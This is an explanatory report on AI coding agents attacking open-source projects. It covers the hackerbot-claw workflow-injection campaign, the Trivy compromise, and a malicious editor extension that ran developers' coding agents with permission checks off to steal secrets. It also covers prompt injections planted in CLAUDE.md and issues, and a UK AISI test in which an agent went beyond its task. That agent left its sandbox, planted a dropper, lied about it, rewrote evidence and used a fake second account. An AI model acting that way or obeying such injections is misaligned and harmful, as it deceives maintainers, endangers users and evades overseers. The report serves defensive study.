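# AI Coding Agents That Compromise Open-Source Repositories, and AI Detection as a Defence

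## How code enters an open-source project, and where an AI agent can tamper with it

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components, and some of the most widely used components each have one unpaid volunteer as their only maintainer. Projects take contributions from strangers, and the companies that use the software seldom know who wrote it.

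A supply-chain attack exploits that arrangement. The attacker alters software that the victims already trust, and the victims install it themselves. People have carried out such attacks for years, and in 2025 and 2026 AI coding agents began to appear in them too. An AI coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and change code over many steps without a person approving each one. Some agents attacked projects because their operators told them to, some followed instructions that an outsider had planted, and some went beyond their assigned task. Over the same period, developers began using AI systems to look for malicious code and misbehaving agents.

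### From pull request to installed package

Participants at a government meeting on software security said that customers of a commercial product have to trust the vendor, while users of open-source software trust the code and the process that delivered it (*S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, 2026). This section therefore follows one change through that process.

A project keeps its code and the history of changes to it in a repository, usually on a platform such as GitHub. A few people, the maintainers, can accept changes and publish releases. An outsider who wants to fix something copies the repository (the copy is called a "fork"), edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the edit to the project. In most public projects, anyone with an account can do this. Opening a pull request gives the outsider no rights over the project's code, but it does let them submit text and code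 to the person or program that handles the proposal next.

Projects often use a build workflow, a script that the platform runs automatically to test, build or publish the project. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions. Workflows frequently hold access tokens, secret strings that let a program act on a repository, a registry or a cloud account with the owner's rights. This is a problem when a stranger submits code, because the tests must run that code to be useful, and the machine that runs them may hold the project's secrets.

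GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how the platform tries to keep code from outside pull requests away from a project's secrets. Under the ordinary pull request trigger, a workflow started from a fork gets a read-only token and no other secrets. A maintainer may also have to approve the run first, and GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to be especially alert to changes in the workflow files themselves. The other trigger, pull_request_target, gives the job the project's secrets and a more powerful token. This is safe as long as the job runs only the project's own code. If the job fetches and runs code from the pull request, a stranger's test script runs with the project's rights, possibly before any human has read it. GitHub traces multiple supply-chain compromises to this mistake.

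At this step, the project trusts its own configuration. If the configuration is wrong, an attacker can steal tokens and, depending on what those tokens permit, may be able to change the code or publish a release without review. According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), the platform will block the riskier trigger in public repositories from that date unless a policy explicitly allows it. Neither this rule nor an earlier safeguard covers private repositories. Under the earlier safeguard, in force since July 28, 2026, GitHub holds suspicious workflow runs until a collaborator approves them. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes an attacker who used more than 850 compromised accounts to plant workflows, which the hold stopped in public repositories but which ran in private ones.

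The next step is human review, in which a maintainer reads the change, looks at the test results and decides whether to merge it. The project relies on the maintainer to pay attention and on the contributor to describe the change's purpose honestly. If an attacker fools the maintainer, the code enters the official source with the maintainer's approval and is treated as legitimate at every later step. An attacker who already has a maintainer's rights doesn't need to fool anyone. *Supply chain threats*, a guide from the security framework SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange where a contractor with access to the repository pushed a change that redirected funds to the contractor. A second reviewer could have caught the change, but a project with only one volunteer doesn't have a second reviewer.

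Once the change is in the repository, a maintainer (or a workflow acting for one) builds a release and uploads it to a package registry, a public service from which developers install software, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or RubyGems for Ruby. To accept a release, the registry relies mainly on the account or token used to upload it. Whoever controls that account can ship unreviewed code that was never in the repository. *Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026* (Malik, 2026), a study for the security company Rubrik, ranks the takeover of an Axios maintainer's npm account as the most critical compromise of January to July 2026. Axios is a JavaScript library with over 100 million downloads a week, though the confirmed impact was limited to 19 organisations.

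Automated publishing can also release bad code without anyone touching the registry. In November 2026 an attacker with stolen GitHub credentials pushed a credential-stealing script into tens of thousands of repositories. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that automated publishing then carried the script into a package on Packagist, the PHP registry, and into a Go module. The Go copy was harmless to people who installed it because it was in a workflow file that Go builds never run. The script also forged passing test results to get past rules that block merging until tests pass.

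The last step is installation. A developer asks for one package, and the package manager fetches it, its dependencies and their dependencies. Some packages run a script as they install. The developer trusts the registry, the package's name and everyone upstream, and a compromise gives the attacker access to developers' machines and company servers. Those machines hold more tokens, which the attacker can use to get into more repositories. Malik found that attackers stole credentials in 176 of the 335 incidents where their behaviour was known, and used malware that spreads itself in nearly a quarter of them.

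The best-known attack on this path needed no AI. Its target was XZ Utils, a compression library widely used on Linux systems, which one unpaid maintainer had run for years. On October 29, 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless patch. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what followed. In the spring of 2022, several people, probably invented for the purpose, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to hand over control. By the end of that year Jia Tan was merging changes directly, and in March 2023 he published a release. In February 2024 he released a version with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. Part of the backdoor was in the repository, disguised as test data, but Przymus and Durieux point out that the altered build script was only in the release package,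 so someone reading the repository would have missed it. Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins on his machine were using too much processor time. His disclosure, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), came two years and five months after the first patch. It reports that login time had risen from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, and that the Linux distributions that had adopted the bad versions had mostly done so in pre-release editions.

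### What an AI coding agent can do, and on whose behalf

Most of the effort in the XZ operation went into writing useful patches, answering mail and maintaining several identities. Przymus and Durieux warned in 2025 that growing automation in software engineering could make such attacks easier to mount. Coding agents are the obvious candidate for automating this work.

An agent works in a loop. The model receives text containing the task, some of the project's files and the results of earlier steps, and replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. A host program carries out the request and adds the output to the text, and the loop repeats. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI coding tools into six levels by what they may do without permission. Two thresholds between levels matter for security.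 At one, the tool goes from only proposing edits to running commands and installing packages, so a mistake can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At the next, the human no longer approves individual steps and sees only the finished result, such as a pull request. The same product can fall on either side of these thresholds depending on how its user sets it up.

Coding agents get broader access than most new human contributors. Jha and colleagues list read and write access to repositories, permission to run shell commands and install packages, links to build workflows and, in some deployments, access to cloud infrastructure and live services. An agent that runs on a developer's own machine can often also reach any tokens the developer has stored there, and it usually has some network access because it has to download packages and connect to the platform.

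Contributors now use AI agents to write changes and open pull requests. Maintainers, who have more pull requests to read than before, use agents to sort incoming reports, review code and suggest fixes. A stranger's pull request may therefore be written by one agent and first read by another, which may have the project's access tokens.

That second arrangement changes what an unmerged pull request can do. Previously, text in the description could mislead a person but could not run. An agent reads the description in the same stream as its instructions, and Jha and colleagues stress that nothing in that stream enforces a separation between instructions and data. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places text where an AI system will read it, worded so that the system takes it for an instruction. Such text is harder to filter out in a repository than elsewhere because documentation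 is full of legitimate instructions ("install this, then run that"). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) observes that authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when no single one is harmful, so the individual steps need not look suspicious. For example, reading a configuration file and posting a comment are both normal, but posting the file's contents in the comment may give away the project's secrets.

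### What counts as a compromise

SLSA defines a threat to source integrity as the potential for an adversary to introduce a change that "does not reflect the intent of the software producer", including an unauthorised change by an authorised person. This definition is a good starting point, but it covers only source code and requires an adversary. A broader definition fits the incidents involving agents better: a compromise occurs when a person or an agent alters a project's code or releases, or takes or uses its secrets, without the maintainers' authorisation. Approval that a contributor gets by deceit does not count as authorisation.

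Under this definition, a bad pull request is not a compromise, however many an agent sends, because the maintainers can refuse it, even though it wastes their time. An accidental security hole is not a compromise either, although AI tools produce many of them. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications built largely by prompting an AI, which found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. If an attacker later exploits such a hole, that is a compromise, but the remedy for the hole itself is better testing and more careful review.

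Tampering differs from an ordinary contribution in authorisation and purpose. Four days after publishing the first backdoored release of XZ, Jia Tan made a change containing a subtle typo that switched off support for a Linux security feature. The same typo from a tired volunteer would have been a bug. A reviewer, human or machine, who sees only the code will sometimes be unable to tell whether such a flaw is deliberate.

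### Where the harmful aim comes from

It is useful to sort the incidents by who wanted the harm.

An attacker-run agent is one whose operator set it to attack, such as hackerbot-claw, which attacked other people's build workflows in 2026. The targeted project can't influence the agent and sees only an account and what it submits. The project therefore defends itself much as it would against a human attacker, by limiting what a stranger's pull request can reach and reviewing submissions carefully. The only other party with leverage is the company that supplies the model, which can train the model to refuse or cut off the customer, but it loses that leverage if the operator runs a downloaded model.

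A hijacked agent has a legitimate task, but an outsider's text or code has turned it to the outsider's purpose. The outsider may have no access rights and uses the agent's instead. Because the operator is on the defenders' side, they can take away the agent's access tokens, keep untrusted text from reaching it, or monitor its actions and stop it. Defenders don't have these options against an agent run by an attacker.

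An out-of-scope agent may have no attacker behind it. While pursuing its assigned task, it acts on systems or people without authorisation. Filtering for malicious instructions does not help, because the instructions were not malicious, so the operator must confine and monitor the agent. To the affected project, the agent's activity may look identical to that of an agent run by an attacker, and the operator usually holds the records that would show which it was.

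Jha and colleagues divide the cases differently. Their category of "compromised agents" includes both agents that an outsider has manipulated and agents whose own decisions are unreliable. This works well enough for cataloguing damage but is less useful for choosing a defence, because cleaning up the text an agent reads would protect against manipulation but not against an agent that oversteps by itself. Real incidents can also combine the two, for instance when an agent ordered to attack one target moves on to another that nobody named.

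No sound count exists of how often AI agents tamper with open-source projects. Malik examined 461 supply-chain incidents between January 1 and July 28, 2026 and found AI involved in 85 of them, about 18%. In most of these, AI software was the target or a marketplace for AI add-ons distributed the malware. Malik also mentions automated attacks with AI, but doesn't give the number of incidents in which an agent was the actor. The totals may also be unreliable, because his monthly figures add up to 228, about half of 461.

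An attack's scale and speed are poor evidence that an AI agent carried it out. Malik describes one campaign that compromised 5,561 GitHub repositories in six hours. Help Net Security reports that in the November campaign, 4,837 hijacked accounts opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Neither source identifies an AI agent as the attacker, and an ordinary script could have carried out either campaign. The evidence about agents as attackers comes from individually investigated incidents, and nobody yet knows what share of all attacks agents carry out.

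## Attacks through automated build workflows: hackerbot-claw

In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw, whose profile described it as an AI agent, began attacking open-source repositories through their build workflows. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), an analysis for the company Pillar Security, calls this the first publicly documented campaign in which an AI agent attacked live open-source projects from start to finish. The break-ins are well documented, but it is much less certain that an AI was in charge or that this account did the worst of the damage.

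### The weakness in the workflows

Each workflow that the account exploited let an outsider's input run with the project's own permissions. Some misused the pull_request_target trigger and ran the pull request's code. Maintainers can make this mistake while believing they have avoided it. A workflow in Trivy, a widely used scanner for known software vulnerabilities, had a comment that it never executed code from pull requests, but Cohen found that one of its setup steps came from the pull request's files, so an outsider could rewrite that step.

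Other workflows inserted text from the pull request into a script. For example, a script may contain a placeholder for the branch name, which GitHub Actions fills in before the shell (the program that executes the script) reads it. If the branch name contains a command, the shell runs it as if the maintainer had written it. File names and pull request titles carry the same risk. In InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects*, the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command.

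Several workflows also started whenever someone posted a particular comment on a pull request, without checking who had posted it. An outsider could therefore both supply the hostile input and start the workflow. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lists the missing check among the conditions the attacker looked for.

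### The campaign, February 20 to March 2

Someone created the account on February 20 and spent the following week on its infrastructure. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes what came next in the most detail. Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for build workflows. On its profile, the account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5", a model made by Anthropic, and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Cohen checked the wallets and found that nobody had ever paid anything in. According to the profile, the agent loaded an index of nine classes of weakness with 47 sub-patterns, scanned public repositories for them, confirmed what it found and attacked. SC Media relays the account's claim to have scanned nearly 47,391 repositories.

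The attacks started on the morning of February 27 with Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. In Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent, the account opened a pull request with a one-character edit from a branch whose name contained a command, then posted a comment that started a formatting workflow. Someone closed the pull request after five minutes. Sharma thinks the command probably ran, because a step that should take milliseconds took two minutes and 38 seconds. Cohen treats this as unconfirmed.

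*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes the attack on Datadog from the company's side. Datadog's AI reviewer flagged the first pull request within a minute, but a second one 18 minutes later succeeded in running a command placed in a file name. The attacker used the workflow's permissions to create a branch and push a harmless commit, but could go no further because rules covering all of Datadog's repositories stopped the workflow from changing the main branch or the release tags, and the workflow held no critical secrets.

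The next target was awesome-go, a list of Go programming language software with more than 140,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. One of its workflows ran a quality check on every pull request, using the pull request's own copy of the checking program. The account added code to that program that would run before the genuine checks. It opened six pull requests over 18 hours. Sharma says the first four failed because the workflow had trouble fetching the code, while Cohen reads them as deliberate probes, each closed within a minute. The fifth worked, and the quality check took more than five minutes. Eleven minutes later, the account opened the sixth, which included code that sent the workflow's token to the attacker's server.

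That token had permission to push commits and merge pull requests. It expired after about an hour, and according to Cohen nobody has established whether the attacker used it. Since awesome-go is a list of links, a malicious edit would have sent readers to the wrong software but would not itself have run on their machines.

On the same evening, the account attacked akri, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project. It put an undisguised command at the top of a version script and posted the comment that started the workflow. The script ran, and the workflow failed only later, when trying to push its changes. The last known target was RustPython, a Python interpreter, on March 2. The account again hid a command in a branch name. The shell began to execute it, but an encoding error stopped the command before it could download anything.

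Between its two rounds at awesome-go, the account had also attacked Trivy and a project with an AI reviewer.

### Trivy: one token and two accounts

Early reports blamed hackerbot-claw for everything that happened to Trivy. In Sharma's reconstruction, the account opened a pull request on February 28 that altered the workflow's setup step. When the workflow ran that step, it exposed a personal access token belonging to Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy. Nineteen minutes later, someone used the token to push a commit that defaced the project's front page with a message in internet slang, whose author claimed to have revoked the leaked token to keep the project safe. The attacker then deleted years of releases, replaced the repository with an empty one and published a malicious extension for a code editor.

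Cohen describes all of this as happening within 45 minutes. However, the maintainers' audit logs, summarised in stephane-robert.info's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, show that the events took place over two days and that the trouble began before hackerbot-claw arrived. Another account, MegaGame10418, had exploited the same workflow on February 27. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* describes the code that investigators recovered, which searched the memory of the machine running the workflow for secrets and sent them to an outside address. The timeline below also draws on Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the company's official account of the incident.

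| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 29, 2025 | An automated scanner identifies the weakness in Trivy's workflow | BoostSecurity |
| February 27, 2026, 00:18 | MegaGame10418 opens its pull request | BoostSecurity |
| February 27, 00:27 | MegaGame10418's outside address receives its last request, probably after the token has arrived | BoostSecurity |
| February 27, 12:01 | Unauthorised use of the token begins | stephane-robert.info |
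| February 27 | Version 1.8.12 of the malicious extension appears | stephane-robert.info |
| February 28, 03:28 | hackerbot-claw's code runs in the workflow | Sharma |
| February 28, 03:47 | A commit made with the token defaces the front page | Sharma |
| February 28 | Version 1.8.13 of the extension appears | stephane-robert.info |
| March 1, 00:14 to 00:27 | A script deletes the releases, and an empty repository replaces the real one | stephane-robert.info |
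| March 1 | Aqua discloses the breach and replaces its credentials, but misses some | Aqua Security |
| March 19, 17:43 | An attacker begins publishing malicious versions of Trivy's components | Aqua Security |
| March 22 | The attacker returns and publishes malicious Docker images | Aqua Security |

According to these dates, the extension's first malicious version came out before hackerbot-claw had run any code at Trivy, so the account can't have published it with a token stolen on February 28. Either the same person controlled both accounts, or someone else published the extension.

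Trivy's maintainers at first suspected a single attacker, because the two accounts' country codes, client software and token records seemed to match. Aqua's later post-mortem suggests otherwise. ramimac.me quotes its finding that hackerbot-claw's client software and behaviour differed from those in the other events Aqua inspected, and concludes that MegaGame10418 stole the token. Whoever ran hackerbot-claw also obtained the token. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* notes that Aqua's service account, aqua-bot, created branches named with a robot and a lobster emoji, the same name hackerbot-claw used in its own pull requests.

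The evidence supports blaming hackerbot-claw for a break-in and the defacement. It does not establish who deleted the releases or published the extension, and Aqua's later finding makes a different attacker more likely. The claim to have revoked the token is hard to believe, because the maintainers say someone used it to delete the releases about 20 hours later.

Whatever hackerbot-claw itself was, the extension tried to hijack developers' own AI agents. Whenever a developer opened a project, version 1.8.12 tried to start five coding agents (Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro) in the background, with their permission checks switched off. It gave them a prompt of about 2,000 words, written as a compliance investigation, with instructions to collect keys, tokens and financial data and send them out through any channel they could find. Version 1.8.13 instructed them to upload their findings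 to a new repository in the developer's own account, where the traffic would look normal.

The two versions were available for about 34 hours. Nobody has published installation figures or found a public repository of the kind the later version was meant to create, so it isn't known whether the extension stole anything. Aqua restored Trivy's repository on March 1, and the maintainers found no changes to its source code.

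### The March compromise and TeamPCP

On March 19 an attacker used aqua-bot to publish Trivy 0.69.4, which contained code that steals credentials. The attacker also redirected nearly all the version labels of trivy-action, a component that other projects use to run Trivy in their workflows, to altered code. According to BoostSecurity, over 10,000 workflows use trivy-action. The altered component took whatever secrets it could find and then ran the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected. Homebrew, a package manager for Mac and Linux, automatically picked up the malicious release, built it for six platforms and published it with no human review.

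Aqua Security traces this attack to the February breach. It did not replace all of its credentials on March 1, and the attacker kept access through those that still worked. BoostSecurity thinks it highly likely that the attacker reused the token stolen in February. The link between the two compromises is well supported and comes from the victim's own investigation.

The March attacker's identity is less clear. The malware contained the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a criminal group known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems. Aqua finds the attribution plausible because the malware resembles the group's earlier tools, but says the label could be a false flag.

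Nobody has shown that TeamPCP ran hackerbot-claw. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP supply chain campaign* leaves open whether the group operated the account or used access that someone else had gained. The group may not have needed the account, since MegaGame10418 had probably taken the token a day before hackerbot-claw reached Trivy. Headlines that trace the March compromise to an AI bot leave out this uncertainty.

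### Instructions planted for Claude

About 90 minutes after the Trivy break-in, hackerbot-claw attacked the ambient-code/platform repository, which used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to review pull requests. The review workflow fetched the pull request's files, including CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads for a project's standing instructions. Hackerbot-claw had replaced 109 lines of documentation in that file with instructions to alter the project's front page, commit the change and post a false approval.

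The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to follow the planted instructions. Cohen reports that it identified them within 82 seconds and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later, the account tried again with a milder version that presented a similar request as project policy. Claude refused that too and advised the maintainers not to merge the change.

The account had made a similar attempt the day before at Datadog's main repository, where a Claude-based step assigns incoming issues to teams. It opened two issues containing instructions, one to label every open issue and the other to edit the file that lists who reviews changes, but Claude ignored both.

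Sharma overstates the case, even on his own evidence, when he writes that Claude's detection was the only defence that held in the whole campaign. The ambient-code workflow let Claude use only a few commands for reading and commenting, so it couldn't have changed files even if it had followed the instructions. It could have posted the false approval, and its refusal prevented that. At Datadog, the branch rules contained an attack that had already got through.

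Four refusals in four attempts are also little evidence of how reliably a model resists prompt injection, particularly when the instructions were this crude. In one of the Datadog issues, the attacker openly told the model to disregard all its earlier instructions. A public repository can't easily limit an outsider to four attempts, and in Anthropic's own tests, cited by Hamsen and colleagues, an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6 and 40.7% against the older Sonnet 4.5.

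### How many projects did it break into?

The published counts disagree, and Sharma's report disagrees with itself.

| Source | Repositories | Pull requests | Successful code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, StepSecurity | At least 7 | More than 12 | 4, 5 or 6, in different passages |
| Cohen, Pillar Security | 6 | 14 | 3 confirmed, 2 unconfirmed |
| Robinson, OpenSSF | No figure | No figure | "Several" projects |
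| Hamsen and colleagues, Datadog | 9 | 16 | Confirmed at Datadog, no overall count |

Much of the disagreement comes from the dates. Cohen's count ends on February 28 and leaves out RustPython, where the account opened two pull requests on March 2. Adding those to Cohen's 14 gives the 16 that Hamsen and colleagues found in GitHub's activity log for the account. The log also covers Datadog's main repository, where the account opened only issues. Robinson's advisory, dated March 1, was written as a warning to maintainers while the campaign was still going on, and it describes only the attack on akri in detail.

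The number of successful attacks depends on what counts as a success. Sharma lists confirmed execution at awesome-go and akri, likely execution at Microsoft and Datadog, a full compromise at Trivy and partial execution at RustPython. The total is four without Trivy and RustPython, five with Trivy, and six with both. Sharma updated the report as news came in, which may explain why it contains all three totals. Cohen accepted only cases with firm evidence and listed Datadog as unconfirmed, but Datadog's own logs have since confirmed that case.

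The sources confirm that the attacker's code ran in four cases (Trivy, awesome-go, akri and Datadog). It probably also ran at Microsoft, and an attempt at RustPython failed. If a compromise means altering a project or taking its secrets, rather than only running code, three cases clearly qualify: awesome-go lost a token, someone used Trivy's token to deface the project, and the attacker pushed a commit at Datadog. No source shows what, if anything, the attacker took from akri.

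The same caution applies to other numbers in the coverage. Cohen says the attacker deleted 97 Trivy releases, while InfoQ reports 178. Sharma says Datadog fixed its workflow within nine hours and Cohen says it took more than twelve, but Datadog's own timeline shows about eleven.

### Was it really an autonomous agent?

The model's name comes from the account's profile, where the owner could write anything. BoostSecurity adds that the attacker used an AI agent called OpenClaw, but gives no evidence. Robinson and Sharma both call the campaign autonomous, and Sharma contrasts it with a human attacker working weekends.

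Cohen examined most closely how autonomous the agent was, and gives more than one answer. In the introduction to the analysis, Cohen says it is highly likely that the agent operated autonomously, and in the full report calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". In the detailed assessment, Cohen concludes that a human operator used a language model to carry out the work and that the agent persona was partly a cover story. These statements are compatible if the human chose the targets and general methods while the model wrote and submitted the attacks, which seems to be what Cohen means.

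The main evidence that the attacks were automated is their timing. In one attack, the account copied a repository and made its first change to the copy 11 seconds later. At awesome-go, it ran through probes in 59-second cycles. Nobody types that fast, but an ordinary script with prepared material can, so the timing shows that the attacks were automated but not that they used AI.

The variety of the attacks is better evidence that a language model was involved. The account adapted its method to each project's workflow, and one of its messages to Datadog referred to protective instructions in Datadog's own prompt. Still, a skilled person with a scanner for unsafe workflows could have found these vulnerabilities. BoostSecurity's scanner had found the one in Trivy three months earlier.

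Cohen's evidence for a human operator is also mixed. The account picked well-known organisations, softened its instructions to Claude after the first refusal, and updated its public profile less often soon after the Trivy break-in, as if to attract less attention. A capable agent could have made any of those choices. Cohen also found that someone had started ten of the profile's 69 automated runs by hand, in four sessions. The sessions fell into two daily time windows that would suit a person in the Americas, though Cohen has low confidence in the location. The manual runs are the strongest sign of a person, but they only maintained the profile, and whoever started them may not have directed the attacks.

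A person most likely set up and supervised a largely automated attack, with a language model doing at least some of the work. How much the model decided by itself is unknown. ramimac.me, writing after Aqua's post-mortem, calls hackerbot-claw an automated penetration testing bot, meaning a program that probes systems for weaknesses. GitHub has removed the account, and no investigator has named its operator. The operator's session logs or Anthropic's usage records might show what the person and the model each did, but none of these investigations cites either.

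## Deceiving human maintainers: fake contributors run by AI agents

The workflows that hackerbot-claw attacked ran its code before a maintainer had accepted it. If a project's workflows are sound, an outsider has to fool a person to plant code. In July 2026 an AI agent tried to fool the maintainer of myNetwork, an open-source network scanner, into merging malware. Nobody had told it to attack the project. It was taking a test given by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, and it went outside the test to look for a way to pass.

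### The test

AISI was comparing two versions of a cyber range, a simulated company network where an agent has to find a hidden piece of data. Pignati (2026) explains in *Not an Isolated Case* that the agent starts inside the network in the easier version and has to break in first in the harder one. An agent can solve both without the open internet.

According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times between July 25 and 28, each working alone in a virtual machine. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that the models' providers normally use to block dangerous behaviour. AISI switches them off to measure the most a model can do, and the public can't get the models without them.

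AISI later catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet and published its findings on August 4. Most of the actions involved Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic supplies only to selected customers for security work. The table combines AISI's figures with the number of affected Mythos 5 runs reported in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
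|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI hasn't established that it tested the two named models under matching conditions, and that one Mythos 5 agent took most of the 17 actions.

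### How a real project became the target

That agent was working on the harder range and couldn't find a way in. It started searching the internet for anything related to the exercise, and a series of coincidences led it to two developers who had no connection to AISI.

The range's DNS cache, a record of which internet addresses its machines had recently looked up, showed that one machine regularly contacted GitHub. The agent searched GitHub for a word from the range's fictional setting and found a repository with that word in its name. Activity around that repository led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the DNS cache. The agent concluded from this that the developers belonged to the exercise and that a machine inside the range would automatically install the second developer's software. If it could get malicious code into that software, it would control the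 machine.

None of this was true. It is normal for a computer with development tools to check GitHub every minute or two, and the two name matches were coincidences.

### The pull request and the second account

The agent collected both developers' email addresses and looked through their past activity on GitHub to estimate when its target would be online. GitHub's sign-up checks blocked its first attempts, but it eventually got an account, miraholt31. It used this account to open a pull request to myNetwork that contained a working fix for a crash, bundled with a dropper, a small program that downloads and runs other malware.

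In *UK Cyber Test*, an article for the security company Socket, Gooding reports that AISI found three successive versions of the malicious code, including parts meant to stay inactive during automated tests. The agent replaced each version after someone exposed it. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the earlier versions could have compromised the project's developers and users if merged, but the last relied on an address inside the range and wouldn't have worked elsewhere.

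While the pull request was open, the agent also tried to get its code run by other means. In myPhotos, another project by the same developer, it filed a bug report containing a prompt injection with instructions for three named coding agents to download and run a script. The injection was invisible on the web page but readable by software. The agent also sent the two developers five file transfers under invented names, two with malicious files and three urging the maintainer to merge. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened them. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* adds that the agent switched to Danish for a maintainer who spoke it.

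Then a stranger posted a public warning that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it, rewrote the pull request's history to remove the evidence and, when that failed, described the malicious code as accidentally left over from private testing. It also brought in a second account, lbrandt-dev, in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning in which it planned to post this account's comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal, so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent then used the second account to say that it had reviewed the code and seen no malware, and the first account to thank it for the independent verification.

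The Hacker News writes that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get its malware merged. According to Gooding, the entire run lasted 34.5 hours, including the agent's search for a way into the range, so the argument on GitHub was shorter.

### Who stopped it

The stranger was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Reuters (2026) identified him and confirmed his account from archived GitHub messages and emails. More than 20 companies had turned him down for internships that summer. He came across the pull request while looking for open-source projects to contribute to, hoping to improve his GitHub profile.

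Demir thought the two accounts belonged to people. Their detailed arguments that he had misread the code made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to check his suspicions, and it helped persuade him that he was right. SC Media reports that he also ran the code in isolation after the argument had made him doubt himself, but Gooding and The Hacker News put this test before his first warning. Reuters doesn't mention the test.

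Running the script was risky even in a container, a sealed-off environment on a computer, because the agent could execute commands inside Demir's container while it was running. The agent explored the container and left a program to watch for GitHub tokens. It retrieved nothing, and AISI found no sign that it escaped. An agent can respond within minutes, at any hour, when malware reports to it, so a volunteer who tests such malware needs a container with nothing valuable inside.

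The maintainer closed the pull request "for security reasons" and commented that it contained a dropper. AISI gives the maintainer most of the credit, saying that a human maintainer caught and refused the code. The messages Reuters examined show that Demir raised the alarm and the maintainer eventually agreed with him. It is impossible to say whether the maintainer would have noticed alone. GitHub also helped. It held back the project's automated checks because the account was a first-time contributor, and nobody approved them.

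Claude only gave a second opinion to someone who had already found the malware and wanted to know whether he was mistaken. Finding this pull request among hundreds of harmless ones would be harder for an AI detector.

Under the definition used earlier, the attack on myNetwork was an attempted compromise. The agent altered no project code and took no secrets, but that outcome depended on a student who happened to be working on his résumé. AISI has found no resulting harm, but concedes that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

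### How AISI found out

Nobody at AISI was watching the run. On the morning of July 28, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff read the agent's activity, found the pull request and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. DHInsights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026) reports that the agent stopped its campaign only when it reached its token limit, the cap on how much text it could process. If so, neither Demir's warning nor AISI's alert ended the attack.

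AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages. In one run, another Mythos 5 agent had created 145 GitHub repositories with malicious installation files. GitHub's Dependabot, a service that looks for updates to a project's dependencies, ran one of these files in at least 53 of its containers. GitHub designed those containers to run untrusted code, and AISI found no case of code escaping them.

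The same agent had published a GitHub access token on a public page. Agents in three other runs, which were supposed to be separate, found the token and took over the account. They used a shared repository as a message board, where the first agent left rules of conduct for the others. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says the agent leaked the token so that other agents could use it. Gooding and The Hacker News say instead that the agent was controlling its malware through GitHub and the malware needed the token, which would mean the cooperation began by accident.

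GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the agents that found the token. It also registered with six providers of domain-name and tunnelling services, which can make a private machine reachable from the internet, and exposed a malicious server meant for a machine in the range. iTnews reports that this attack failed because no real system would have contacted the server as it was set up.

### Why it happened

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent was trying to finish its task and kept looking for other ways to do it after the intended one failed, and deceiving people was one of the ways it found. AISI's own mistakes made this more likely.

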